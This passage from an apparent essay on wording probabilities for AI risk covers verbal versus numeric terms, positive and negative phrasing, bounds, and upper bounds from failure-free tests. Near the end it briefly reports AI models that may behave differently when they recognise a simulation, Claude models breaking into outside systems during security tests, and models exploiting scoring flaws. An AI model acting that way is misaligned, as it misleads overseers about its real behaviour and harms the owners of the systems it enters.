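Even so, 60% of people in that study gave answers outside a range printed in front of them. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, who covered the study for SciDev.Net, that respondents may have let their own view of the event influence their answers. If so, people writing about AI should expect the same, because many readers have firm opinions about whether machines could be dangerous. In the 2012 survey, people's politics and beliefs about climate change were associated with how they read the terms, but adding numbers improved their readings whatever those beliefs were.

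Notation may be another cause. The IPCC studies wrote the ranges with one end missing, as in "greater than 90%". Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and others in which people gave less cautious readings when they saw both ends, such as "66–100%", than when they saw "> 66%". Writing out both ends may therefore help, and it takes almost no effort.

### Changing the scale to fit the readers

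If people will not learn an organisation's official meanings for probability terms, the organisation could define the terms as people already understand them. Ho and colleagues tried this with the data from the 24-country study. They took the numbers that Americans gave for each term when it appeared without context, and set the boundary between neighbouring terms at the probability that fitted both equally well. On one version of the scale, "very likely" means 75–100%, "likely" 40–75%, "unlikely" 15–40% and "very unlikely" 0–15%. Roughly 40–50% of British and Australian readings of the IPCC sentences fell inside the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the IPCC's own.

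This is an improvement, and Budescu recommended that the IPCC redraw its boundaries to match. But at least half the readings still fell outside the boundaries, because a scale built from average usage doesn't fit the many people whose usage is far from the average. The new scale would also let an author call a 42% chance "likely", which many careful readers would consider a mistake. For AI risk, it would make the worst problem worse, because "very unlikely" would stretch to 15% and give a one-in-seven chance of a disaster the same label as a one-in-a-million chance.

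### Numbers without the words

Most of these experiments compared words with words plus numbers, so they could not show whether the words contributed anything. An online experiment published in 2021 also tested numbers alone. The researchers analysed answers from 1,202 Canadians and Americans, who read about a humanitarian crisis that threatened 1,000 displaced civilians. They then read an intelligence analyst's forecast about whether half of the civilians would survive, or whether half would die. Some participants read that the outcome was "likely" or "unlikely", others saw the same word with NATO's range for it (60–90% or 10–40%), and others saw only the range. Everyone could consult NATO's table of terms beforehand, although half of those in the words group got a version without the percentages.

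Among readers given only words, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%. Of those who had been able to see the full table, 40% gave a best estimate inside NATO's range, and whether the table included percentages made little difference to the group's best estimates. Among readers given the range itself, 69% gave a best estimate inside it, with or without the word.

Much of the failure came from people who answered within a point of 50%. They made up 37% of the group that saw only words, compared with 9% of those who saw both and 6% of those who saw only numbers. "Fifty-fifty" is a common way of saying "I don't know", and some of these people may have had no number in mind for the word. The forecast may also have encouraged the answer, because it said that *half* of the civilians would survive or die, and participants who saw no other number could easily have used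 that one. The finding that numbers alone do as well as both is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the gap between numbers and words.

Another doubt about all of these experiments is that they ask people for a number, and someone who has just read "60–90%" can answer well by repeating part of it. That shows only a weak form of understanding, but a necessary one, since a reader who cannot report the author's probability can hardly use it.

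Some evidence suggests that adding a word to a number can make readers judge a probability less accurately. Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) described the side effects of a cancer treatment either as affecting "up to 1 in 10" people or as "common" and affecting up to 1 in 10. People overestimated the risk in both cases, but far more when the word was included. An official definition had set "common" at a lower probability than most people take it to mean, and stating the number did not remove the word's effect.

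Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding ‘Unlikely (20% Likelihood)’ or ‘20% Likelihood (Unlikely)’ Outcomes*, asked people which outcome a phrase describes instead of what percentage it stands for. If a graph showed 100 past thefts by AI agents, ranging from $1 million to $10 million, many people would complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the next theft will take $__ million" with a value like 12, which is higher than anything on the graph. Asked for a percentage, they would say that "unlikely" means perhaps 20%, yet they use it for things that never happen. Jenkins and colleagues found this preference for extreme outcomes both when the word stood alone and when a number followed it, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)".

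An author who wants to use both should put the number first, as in "a 20% chance (unlikely)", because the trouble appears when the word comes first. The evidence for this order is weaker than the evidence for giving a number at all, but following it takes no extra space. Small probabilities also need care because "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening.

### The argument over false precision

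Many experts prefer probability words to numbers, even though people have known for decades that the words are vague. The usual reason is that a number suggests more knowledge than the author has. "A 23% chance of an AI-caused banking crisis" looks calculated, but it may be one person's hunch. One of the colleagues whom Kent called "poets" accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". Budescu and colleagues accept the underlying principle that a statement should be as precise as its evidence. They also note that a vague word can cover a disagreement among experts.

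The phrase "serious possibility" hid the board's disagreement because it fitted estimates of both 20% and 80%. The members didn't discover that they disagreed, and outsiders couldn't have guessed it. If a group of AI researchers gives estimates from 2% to 40%, readers learn more from "our estimates ran from 2% to 40%" than from any adjective the group could agree on.

The argument also assumes that a vague word conveys the author's own uncertainty, but it mostly does not. A reader of "very likely" cannot tell whether the author would accept anything from 70% to 99% or is sure of 95%, so the reader fills in a range based on how they use the phrase themselves. Budescu and colleagues doubt that the IPCC meant anything below 70% by "very likely", though a quarter of their participants read it that way.

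A numerical range can match the evidence much better. In the 2009 experiment, one group saw the IPCC's full ranges and another saw narrower ones, about ten points wide for "likely" and five for "very likely". Readers shown the narrower ranges gave ranges for "likely" that were 19 points wide, compared with 32 points in the other group, so readers adjust their own ranges to the author's precision. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest fitting the range to each claim, so that one finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and a better-supported one "likely (80–90%)".

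A range in brackets after a probability word may define the word, as "likely (66–100%)" does on the IPCC's scale, or give the author's judgement about the particular event, as in "likely (80–90%)". Readers cannot tell which is meant, and will naturally take any range as the author's judgement. Suppose an author thinks an event has a 1% chance and writes "very unlikely (0–10%)", as the scale allows. A reader who takes the middle of the range will come away with 5%, five times what the author believes. The author can avoid this by giving their own range or simply writing 1%.

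Wide ranges also have a drawback. Løhre and colleagues found that readers tend to see them as a sign of ignorance. An author can reduce this effect by adding a central figure and saying where the range comes from. Readers are unlikely to mistake "About 10%; the five of us gave figures from 3% to 25%" for the result of a calculation.

Rounding removes most of the remaining risk that a number will look too precise. More than half the percentages in Kucharski's data were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5, so readers are used to treating round numbers as rough. Writing "about 20%" does not rule out 23%. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts put numbers beside their words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Some analysts resisted at first because the figures might look like measurements, but they got used to the practice. The manager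 who ran the trial thought that it drew more attention to the judgements themselves.

Two other motives for using words are less respectable. One is to avoid accountability, which Ho and colleagues mention that numbers may increase, along with exposing errors of judgement. An author who wrote "AI could well cause a crisis" can hardly be wrong. The other is to persuade. Someone who believes that a probability is 57% and wants readers to believe it is higher would have to lie to print 66%, but can honestly write "probable". *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments, one of them with academic researchers who described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. It found that people use language strategically in place of numbers when they want to persuade. Readers may therefore reasonably wonder why an author with a number in mind has not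 printed it.

The fear that a number will look worse than words if a forecast seems wrong may be misplaced. *When unlikely outcomes occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019) found that after an "unlikely" event had happened, forecasters lost the least credibility with participants if they had given a number, whether a single figure or a range. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found the same for low-probability forecasts that seemed wrong afterwards. But the advantage reversed when the improbable event did not happen, and it disappeared for high-probability forecasts. Numbers therefore help to protect the credibility of someone who warns of an improbable event if it happens, though words may look slightly better in the more usual case where it doesn't.

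Readers who are bad with numbers have more trouble than others with probabilities stated in either numbers or words. In both the 2021 experiment and that of Wintle and colleagues, people who scored lower on a numeracy test gave readings further from the official meanings. Some organisations use words partly out of consideration for these readers, but replacing the numbers with words would not remove their difficulty.

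The case for words is strongest when there is no probability to report. If an author has no idea whether the chance is 5% or 70%, "30%" would mislead, and so would "unlikely", which is a vaguer claim about probability. It is more honest to describe the evidence and say that it does not support an estimate, as the IPCC's guidance recommends. Kent used "possible" without a modifier for the same purpose, but he admitted that people also use the word for low odds, so it needs an explanation beside it.

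### Choosing a format

The evidence supports a fairly simple rule:

- If the author cannot defend any number, even a rough one, they should not use a probability word either. They should say what they know and that they cannot estimate the chance.
- If they can, they should print the number, rounded as coarsely as the evidence requires. Where a single figure would claim too much, they should add a range and say what it represents.
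- A word is worth adding if the publisher requires it or the readers are used to a particular scale. It should come after the number, and the text should name the scale.
- A word alone will do where nothing depends on the degree of probability, or where the author is reporting somebody else who gave only a word. In that case it belongs in quotation marks, because translating it into a number would be a guess.

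An author who writes "AI is likely to make bank theft worse" has to settle what would count as worse before choosing a format. Budescu and colleagues point out that readers may disagree about such a sentence because they picture different events, and a percentage can't fix that. Suppose the author means that AI agents will steal more from banks in 2029 than in 2027, measured by the losses banks report. The author puts the chance at 75%, and two of the author's colleagues put it at 65% and 85%.

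| Format | Rewritten sentence | What readers will probably take from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | "AI agents are likely to steal more from banks in 2029 than in 2027, going by reported losses." | Anything from a coin toss to near certainty. Average readings of "likely" were 54% in the 2012 climate survey and 73% in the intelligence experiment, and many people may simply think "50%". |
| Numbers | "There is about a 75% chance that AI agents will steal more from banks in 2029 than in 2027, going by reported losses. Our three estimates ran from 65% to 85%." | A figure in or near the range, for perhaps two readers in three or more. In the 2021 experiment, 69% managed this with a range of 60–90%. |
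| Both | "There is about a 75% chance ('likely' on the IPCC's scale) that AI agents will steal more from banks in 2029 than in 2027, going by reported losses. Our three estimates ran from 65% to 85%." | About the same as with numbers alone. The word gives officials who know the scale something familiar, but a journalist may quote only the word. |

These predictions are partly extrapolated from experiments that used sentences about the climate and foreign affairs and tested official ranges, not a central figure followed by the authors' own estimates. A single figure should be at least as easy to report back as a range. Some readers will interpret 75% as "yes", as Konold's students did, and none of the three formats is known to prevent that.

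For most texts on AI risk, the second version is best. The experiments could detect no benefit from adding the word, as the third version does, and Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) found that people retell numbers more accurately than words. If the publisher insists on "likely", the third version satisfies the rule and still gives every reader the 75%.

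## Describing a small chance of a severe outcome

Many claims about AI risk concern outcomes that the author considers unlikely but very bad. A number is the clearest way to give the chance, but the words around it affect what readers think about. An engineer who puts the chance of an explosion at 5% could say "There is a small chance that the plant will explode" or "The plant is unlikely to explode." Most people would take the first as a warning and the second as reassurance.

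### Positive and negative phrases

The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen called this difference *directionality*. Positive phrases, such as "a chance" or "possible", draw attention to the outcome happening, while negative phrases, such as "unlikely" or "not certain", draw attention to it not happening. "Positive" and "negative" don't refer to whether the outcome is welcome, so "a risk of death" is a positive phrase.

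To test the direction of a phrase, Teigen and a colleague asked people to finish sentences with a reason, as he recounts in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (Teigen, 2025). After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because...", people explain why prices would rise, for instance that demand is growing. After "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because...", they explain why prices would not rise, for instance that new oil fields are opening.

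Whether a phrase points toward an outcome or away from it is separate from the probability it conveys. Teigen described two forecasters, one who said it was possible that oil would reach $20 and one who said it was not quite certain. Two-thirds of people thought the second had the higher probability in mind. But when he told another group that the price had reached $20, two-thirds said the first forecaster had been more right.

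The direction of a phrase also affects the advice people give. In an experiment that Teigen (2022) describes in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, people read about a patient considering a controversial migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended the treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, although both phrases suggest a chance of 30–35%. Of those who saw only a number, 58% recommended it.

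### What "unlikely" suggests besides a probability

The IPCC's scale uses only negative terms for low probabilities. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects readers in eight experiments with 4,150 people.

In one experiment, 481 British residents read either that a climate outcome was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. On average, they took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability (24%) than "a small possibility" (19%). Yet 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". The participants also imagined a scientist using one of the phrases about a 3 °C rise in a televised discussion. When the phrase was "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared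 with 22% when it was "a small possibility".

Writers need to choose the wording carefully, because a phrase can be negative without containing "un-" or "not". "The likelihood is low", which the IPCC also uses, led 86% of people to choose a reason against the event happening. For "There is a small probability", the figure was 43%.

A later experiment compared four ways of describing the same IPCC projection to 802 people:

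| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers whose attention went to the warming happening | Average concern, from 1 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It is unlikely global warming will reach 3 °C" | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| "There is a small probability global warming will reach 3 °C" | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| "There is a 10–33% probability global warming will reach 3 °C" | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
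| "It is likely that global warming will not reach 3 °C" | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The number did as well as the positive phrase. Saying what is likely *not* to happen did no better than "unlikely".

The differences in concern were too small to distinguish from chance, which Juanchich and colleagues had not expected. One participant suggested this was because the negative sentence could itself cause alarm by sounding like a denial of the danger. The next experiment, with 873 people, did find more concern with "a small probability" than with "unlikely". Because only one of the two experiments found a clear difference, an author should not count on a positive phrase to worry readers more than a negative one.

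When 414 people read newspaper headlines about warming in Australia, those who saw "unlikely" thought the forecast had weaker evidence behind it and that fewer scientists would agree with it. The gap in perceived agreement was more than one standard deviation. For a headline about declining rainfall in Africa, that gap was only a fifth of a standard deviation, and there was no clear difference in perceived evidence.

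Prior beliefs probably explain much of this unevenness. In the experiment with 873 people, "unlikely" reduced perceived agreement and evidence when the forecast was for modest warming, which participants already expected. When the forecast was for more warming than they expected, the wording made no clear difference to either. Most people know that climate scientists warn about warming, so a scientist who calls a modest rise "unlikely" may sound like a dissenter. The public has a less settled idea of what AI researchers agree on, and many people would find an AI catastrophe more extreme than they expect. The effect on perceived agreement could therefore be weak for the claims that worry AI researchers most, though participants in these experiments did not read about AI.

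### Decisions and trust

An earlier study, Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota's *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (2020), tested how the two kinds of phrase affect decisions. In it, 55 people at a British university played a landslide expert and each made 48 decisions about whether to evacuate an area. Half the forecasts used the IPCC's wording and half used positive versions such as "a small probability". The real chance of a landslide was 1%, 10%, 33% or 66%. Participants gained 20 points for a correct evacuation, lost 5 for an unnecessary one, and lost 50 for failing to evacuate before a landslide.

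With the positive wording, people failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of decisions, compared with 11% with the IPCC's wording. But they evacuated when there was no landslide in 31% of decisions, compared with 17%. They were wrong more often overall (37% against 28%) but scored more points, because they lost ten times as many points for a miss as for a false alarm.

The payoffs determine which kind of caution is sensible. If the chance of a landslide is *p*, evacuating earns 20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points on average and staying loses 50*p*. Evacuating is better whenever *p* is above 1/15, or about 6.7%, which was true of three of the four chances in the game. If the penalties were swapped, to 50 points for a false alarm and 5 for a miss, staying would be better at all four.

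The participants then imagined that a community had stayed put because of a forecast and that a landslide had killed many people. They blamed the forecaster less, and trusted the next forecast more, if the forecast had used the positive wording. This is encouraging for anyone who writes about rare disasters, but someone who warns every year of a small chance of an AI disaster will mostly see years without one. The survey did not measure trust after a false alarm, so it provides little evidence of how readers would regard such warnings. It is a bad sign, though, that participants found the negative wording more useful for all but the medium probabilities.

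### What "could" does to a quantity

Likelihood scales leave out "can", the word people use most when they talk about danger. When Teigen and his colleagues asked people why something was risky, fewer than 15% of the explanations mentioned probability or frequency. People said that climbing is risky because you "can" fall and be killed. "AI could..." sentences also describe a possible outcome without giving its probability, and they become misleading when a quantity follows "could".

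The *extremity effect* makes it hard to describe a small chance of a severe outcome. Researchers show people a range of results, such as how long 100 computer batteries lasted, and ask them to complete a sentence with a number. If the batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people typically write that a battery *will* last 1.5 hours and that it *can* last 3.5 hours, though few batteries lasted that long. For a *likely* duration, they choose a value in the middle. For an *unlikely* one, they often choose a value beyond any in the results. Jenkins and colleagues found this with the phrase "unlikely (20% likelihood)".

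In the 2025 experiment with 481 people, 60% of those given the word "unlikely" chose a sea-level rise that no climate model had produced, compared with 11% of those given "a small possibility". In the "unlikely" group, people who had answered every question about the graph correctly made this choice as often as the rest, so poor graph reading does not explain the effect. An author who writes that an AI accident is "unlikely to kill 1,000 people" may lead readers to think that no analysis produced a figure that high, even if one in twenty did.

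"Could" misleads in the opposite way, because readers do not see the range that the value came from. In five experiments in *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018), people used "can", "could", "may" and "possible" for the highest values in a range, whatever their probability, but believed that outcomes described this way had a substantial chance of happening. According to a later paper, the same participants in Juanchich and Sirota's *How much will the sea level rise?* called a rise of 45 cm "possible" when it appeared in 10% of the projections, then put its chance at 50%.

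Suppose a bank's analysts run 100 simulations of next year's thefts by AI agents. The total is usually about $5 million, never below $1 million, and reaches $10 million in five runs. The analysts write in a press release, "AI agents could steal $10 million next year." The sentence is true, but a reader who takes "could" to mean about 50% will overestimate the chance tenfold. "AI agents will steal $1 million" would also be true if readers understood $1 million as a minimum, but it would make the problem look much smaller. Both sentences omit the most useful figure, the usual total of about $5 million. The analysts could write, "We expect thefts of about $5 million. In 5 of our 100 simulations, the total reached $10 million."

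The choice of word seems to lead people to the extreme value, since they do not otherwise prefer extremes. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023), participants chose both the phrase and the number, and only about 15% of the predictions used a value at or beyond the ends of the range. Authors who write down the value they expect before deciding how to describe the rest of the range are therefore less likely to lead with the worst case by accident.

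A claim without a quantity, such as "AI could cause human extinction", has no range to pick from and means only that the probability is above zero.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

"Could" tends to make a small chance sound too large. In L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, an official made the opposite mistake and described a small chance as no danger.

Small tremors had shaken the area around L'Aquila for months, and a local technician was alarming people with predictions of a large earthquake. On 31 March 2009, members of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Italian government, met in the city. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but could not be ruled out absolutely. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, said in a television interview that there was no danger.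 He claimed that scientists considered the situation favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine.

The earthquake struck in the early hours of 6 April and killed more than 300 people. Relatives of some of the dead told a court that their families had traditionally gone outside after a tremor, but that the official reassurances had persuaded them to stay indoors that night.

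In October 2012 the court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case was about how they had assessed the risk and reassured the public, though many news reports said that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which it suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

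L'Aquila is poor evidence for choosing "a small chance" over "unlikely", though people often cite it as evidence about how to word a risk. The public heard "no danger", along with a mistaken physical explanation, so they were not misreading "unlikely" as "no". De Bernardinis gave that message in an interview recorded before the meeting, so nothing Boschi said at the meeting could have caused it. Boschi's sentence mentioned both possibilities, but it made no difference because residents did not hear it. Nobody can know whether "there is a small chance of a large earthquake" would have sent more people outside.

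The case does support the narrower point that an unqualified reassurance can lead people to skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. If an AI developer's engineers estimate a 5% chance of a fatal accident, its spokesperson should not tell the public that the system is safe.

### How severity changes the reading of a word

Readers may also take the same word to mean a different probability when the outcome is severe. In the usual account of this *severity effect*, people read "possible" as a higher chance for a serious illness than for a mild one. The evidence is mixed because serious events also tend to be rare, and people read the same word as a lower chance when the event is rare.

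Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that people's readings of probability words depend on both how common and how severe the outcome is. In one experiment, people estimated the probability a doctor meant by phrases such as "slight chance" when talking about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. At first they gave lower figures for the more serious conditions. Once they learned that the conditions were equally common, their figures rose with severity, but fell again for life-threatening conditions.

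Readers may take a probability word to mean a lower chance when the outcome is severe. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag surveyed 152 science students in Boston about weather forecasts. Some students chose words to describe a 10% chance of either a devastating hurricane or early snow flurries, and they tended to choose stronger words for the hurricane. Others read that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", and they gave lower probabilities for the hurricane. Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate grave dangers and that listeners allow for it. If so, readers would infer too low a probability even from an author who used the words exactly as a scale defines them. But the students may have thought that a hurricane in Boston was rarer than snow, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of severity from that of rarity.

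The evidence for an upward effect is stronger in medicine. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or doubtful?*, attribute the effect to politeness. People expect a doctor to soften bad news, so they hear "possibly cancer" as a tactful way of saying "probably cancer". In a doctoral thesis reporting eight preregistered experiments on several kinds of ambiguous language, Clelland also found that the severity bias leads people to overestimate health risks. Filkukova and Teigen's *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* reports related experiments on products such as drugs and cosmetics, in which people thought harmful side effects that "can" happen were more common than intended benefits.

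It is unclear whether readers will take a verbal probability of an AI catastrophe as higher or lower than the writer meant. They may lower their estimates because no such catastrophe has happened, or raise them because they suspect that a company is softening bad news. This is another reason to print a number, though people can misremember numbers too. Patt and Schrag describe an experiment in which people read that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching malaria. Those who thought the destination was Calcutta later remembered a higher figure than those who thought it was Honolulu.

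### One accident in three wordings

Suppose an electricity company lets AI agents reroute power without human approval. Its engineers estimate a 5% chance that, within ten years, the agents will cause a blackout that kills more than 100 people. They could report this in three ways:

| Form | Sentence | Bias it invites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | "The agents are unlikely (5%) to cause a blackout that kills more than 100 people in the next ten years." | Readers think of reasons why it won't happen and may neglect precautions. Some may assume that the engineers disagree, or that 100 deaths is beyond anything the analysis produced. |
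| Positive | "There is a small chance (5%) that the agents will cause a blackout that kills more than 100 people in the next ten years." | Readers think of ways it could happen and may take precautions that cost more than they are worth. A journalist who drops "small" and "5%" is left with a warning of unknown size. |
| Two-sided | "There is a 5% chance that the agents will cause a blackout that kills more than 100 people in the next ten years, and a 95% chance that they will not." | Probably the least, but the sentence is longer, and anyone can quote one half without the other. The order may also matter, since the danger comes first. |

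The two-sided form seems best for a report that people will use to make a decision. Both Teigen and the 2020 study by Juanchich and colleagues suggest pairing the two directions, and the 2020 study gives the example "it is unlikely but there is a small probability". The studies above did not test such sentences against the other forms, so this recommendation is based on what is known about each half. If there is room for only one half, the engineers should keep "a 5% chance that the agents will cause...", because it names the event that people may need to prepare for.

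Whether a probability phrase warns or reassures depends on which event the sentence is about. "The safeguards are unlikely to hold" is a warning, even though "unlikely" is a negative phrase, while "there is a chance that the safeguards will hold" uses a positive phrase and sounds hopeful. Replacing every "unlikely" with "a small chance" would therefore weaken some warnings.

### Whether positive wording is itself a nudge

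An author who picks "a small chance" because it makes people more cautious is steering them, and some readers will object to that. Juanchich and colleagues openly acknowledge this steering in the 2020 study, where they argue that no wording is completely neutral. They advise people who think climate action is necessary to use positive phrases for climate change, and suggest negative phrases where false alarms do more harm than misses, as in criminal trials.

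This advice is awkward to apply to AI risk because people disagree about which mistake is worse. An author who fears catastrophe could follow it and write "a small chance", while a lobbyist who thinks regulation will do more harm than AI could also follow it and write "unlikely". Their wording would reflect the policies they prefer, but readers could easily mistake it for information about the danger.

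A better defence of positive wording is that the choice between positive and negative wording can show readers whether a probability is higher or lower than they expected. People tend to call a 30% probability "unlikely" after someone has suggested 50%, and "a chance" after someone has suggested 10%. If most readers assume that an AI agent cannot cause a fatal blackout, a writer can correct them by saying "there is a chance that it will". If they have just read that disaster is inevitable, "it is unlikely" is more useful. But this works only when the writer knows what readers already believe, and a public report on AI will reach some people who hold the first belief and others who hold the second.

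In the 2025 study, "a 10–33% probability" directed attention to the warming about as strongly as "a small probability" did, so numbers do not remove the problem entirely. But they let readers check whether the implied advice makes sense. Suppose keeping human approval would prevent the blackout, and the company puts the harm from a blackout at $1 billion. Avoiding a 5% chance of that harm is worth $50 million. Keeping human approval is then worthwhile if it costs $30 million over the ten years, but not $80 million, whichever phrase the engineers use.

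Authors can also check their wording by replacing the disaster with a benefit of the same probability. An author who would write "there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a deadly blackout" but "AI is unlikely to cure this cancer", with 5% in mind both times, is using the direction of the wording to argue. Writing both sentences in the same form avoids this.

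## Stating a lower or an upper bound

An author who cannot defend a single figure can often defend a lower or upper bound, such as "at least 5%" for the chance of a $100 million theft by AI agents. Many readers will take this to mean that the chance is close to 5%, which is a reasonable inference under the ordinary rules of conversation.

### What readers hear in a bound

People expect a speaker to be as informative as the occasion requires, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. Teigen applies it to a forecast that temperatures will rise by "at least 1.5 degrees". Taken literally, this allows any higher figure, but a listener will expect something like 1.7, because a scientist with a much larger rise in mind would have named a higher minimum. The 1.7 is an illustration, not a measurement, since researchers have rarely studied how people interpret one-sided estimates.

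Readers cannot safely infer that a total is close to its lower bound when the author stopped at that number because the evidence ran out, as with a count of only the thefts that banks reported. They cannot tell from "at least $40 million" whether the author thinks the total is about $45 million or has no idea, so the author has to say which.

Bounds also suggest whether a quantity is large or small. Teigen describes experiments on this effect that he and his colleagues published in 2007. If a product costs between $100 and $150, a speaker can truthfully say that it costs "at least $100", which suggests that it is expensive, or "less than $150", which suggests that it is affordable, even though $100 is the smaller number. Similarly, an author who estimates next year's thefts at $20–90 million can make them sound serious by writing "more than $20 million" or minor by writing "less than $90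 million".

Bounds on probabilities work the same way. Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, ran three experiments with climate forecasts. In one, people who read that a glacier had an "over 30% chance" of shrinking to half its size mostly gave reasons why it would melt, while those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down. A 40% chance fits both descriptions. So "over" has the same effect as "a small chance", and "under" has the same effect as "unlikely". People also inferred from the bounds what the forecaster believed and whether the probability was rising or falling. A developer that reports "over 5%" without giving last year's figure may therefore seem to be reporting an increase.

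Upper bounds need more care than lower ones. *Framing of imprecise quantities* (Halberg and Teigen, 2009) reports three studies in which lower bounds were more common and seemed appropriate in more contexts, while people heard upper bounds as negations. "More than 30 papers" may just be a round number, but "less than 40 papers" sounds like a criticism of the academic who wrote them. If someone claims that the chance of AI catastrophe is 50%, a researcher may reply that "the chance of catastrophe is less than 10%" and still be very worried about a chance of 9%. Someone who sees only the reply will probably think the researcher is dismissing the danger.

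Readers may infer a bound that the author didn't state. In the experiment about 1,000 displaced civilians, people who read that half would probably survive or die also gave an exact number of survivors or deaths. Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, analysed the answers from 902 people and ran two more experiments. They reasoned that if people take "half" to mean exactly half, "it is likely that half will survive" and "it is likely that half will die" should both lead to estimates of about 500 survivors. If people take it to mean "at least half", the first should lead to estimates of more than 500 survivors and the second to fewer than 500, and "unlikely" should reverse the pattern. All three experiments supported the "at least" reading. In two of them, people who were better with numbers were more likely to read "half" this way, so the reading is not simply a mistake.

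The scenario was unusual and "half" is vague, so the result may not apply to "$43.2 million". Still, an author who means a central estimate should say so, as in "about $40 million, and the total is as likely to be lower as higher".

### What a clean test record shows

Upper bounds on AI failure rates often come from tests with no failures. Suppose a bank runs an agent through 300 simulated transfers and it never pays the wrong account. If the trials are independent and the agent fails each one with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 trials and a failure rate of 1%, this is about 5%. Any higher rate would make zero failures less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound.

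When no failures occur in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*. It is roughly 10% after 30 trials without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure in the bank's 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The 1% is an upper bound on how often the agent fails, not an estimate. If the agent makes a million transfers a year, a failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 wrong payments. The test does not show that there will be anywhere near that many, but it does not rule out that number. To get the bound down to one in a million, the bank would need about three million trials without a failure.

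The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task usually are not. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives an example on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining third. If the bank's 300 trials were 10 scenarios repeated 30 times each, they might provide little more evidence than 10 independent trials, which would give a bound of 26%.

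The same arithmetic applies to the length of task that a model can complete 99% of the time, which people have asked METR to measure. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, the same as the number of failure-free trials that the rule requires for a 1% failure rate. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, no model would score above 98%, and every model would seem unable to reach 99% on tasks of any length.

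A bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. The bank's figure does not cover fraudsters who try to trick the agent if no simulated transfer included one. It may not cover real transfers at all if the agent can recognise a simulation and behaves differently in one.

The search method matters too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, so three turned out to be a lower bound. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

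The four known incidents are a small test of that larger search, which found all of them. With no misses in four trials, the 95% upper bound on the share of such incidents it misses is 53% (the approximation 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials). On this evidence alone, the search could be missing half of them. All four incidents also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might do worse on incidents of another kind.

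If a model breaks into a company's network once, it has that ability, at least under those conditions, which gives a lower bound on its capabilities. A failed attempt does not give an upper bound, because the tester may have written a poor prompt, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too soon. METR tries to reduce this problem by adjusting its software for each model on a practice set of tasks and checking whether the model had enough computing budget. It also checks successes, since models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

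Reporting a failure honestly therefore means saying who tried and how. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of them useful. This result supports the statement "None of the models METR tried designed an evaluation that its staff found useful", but "AI cannot design useful evaluations" would turn it into an upper bound.

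### METR's time horizons

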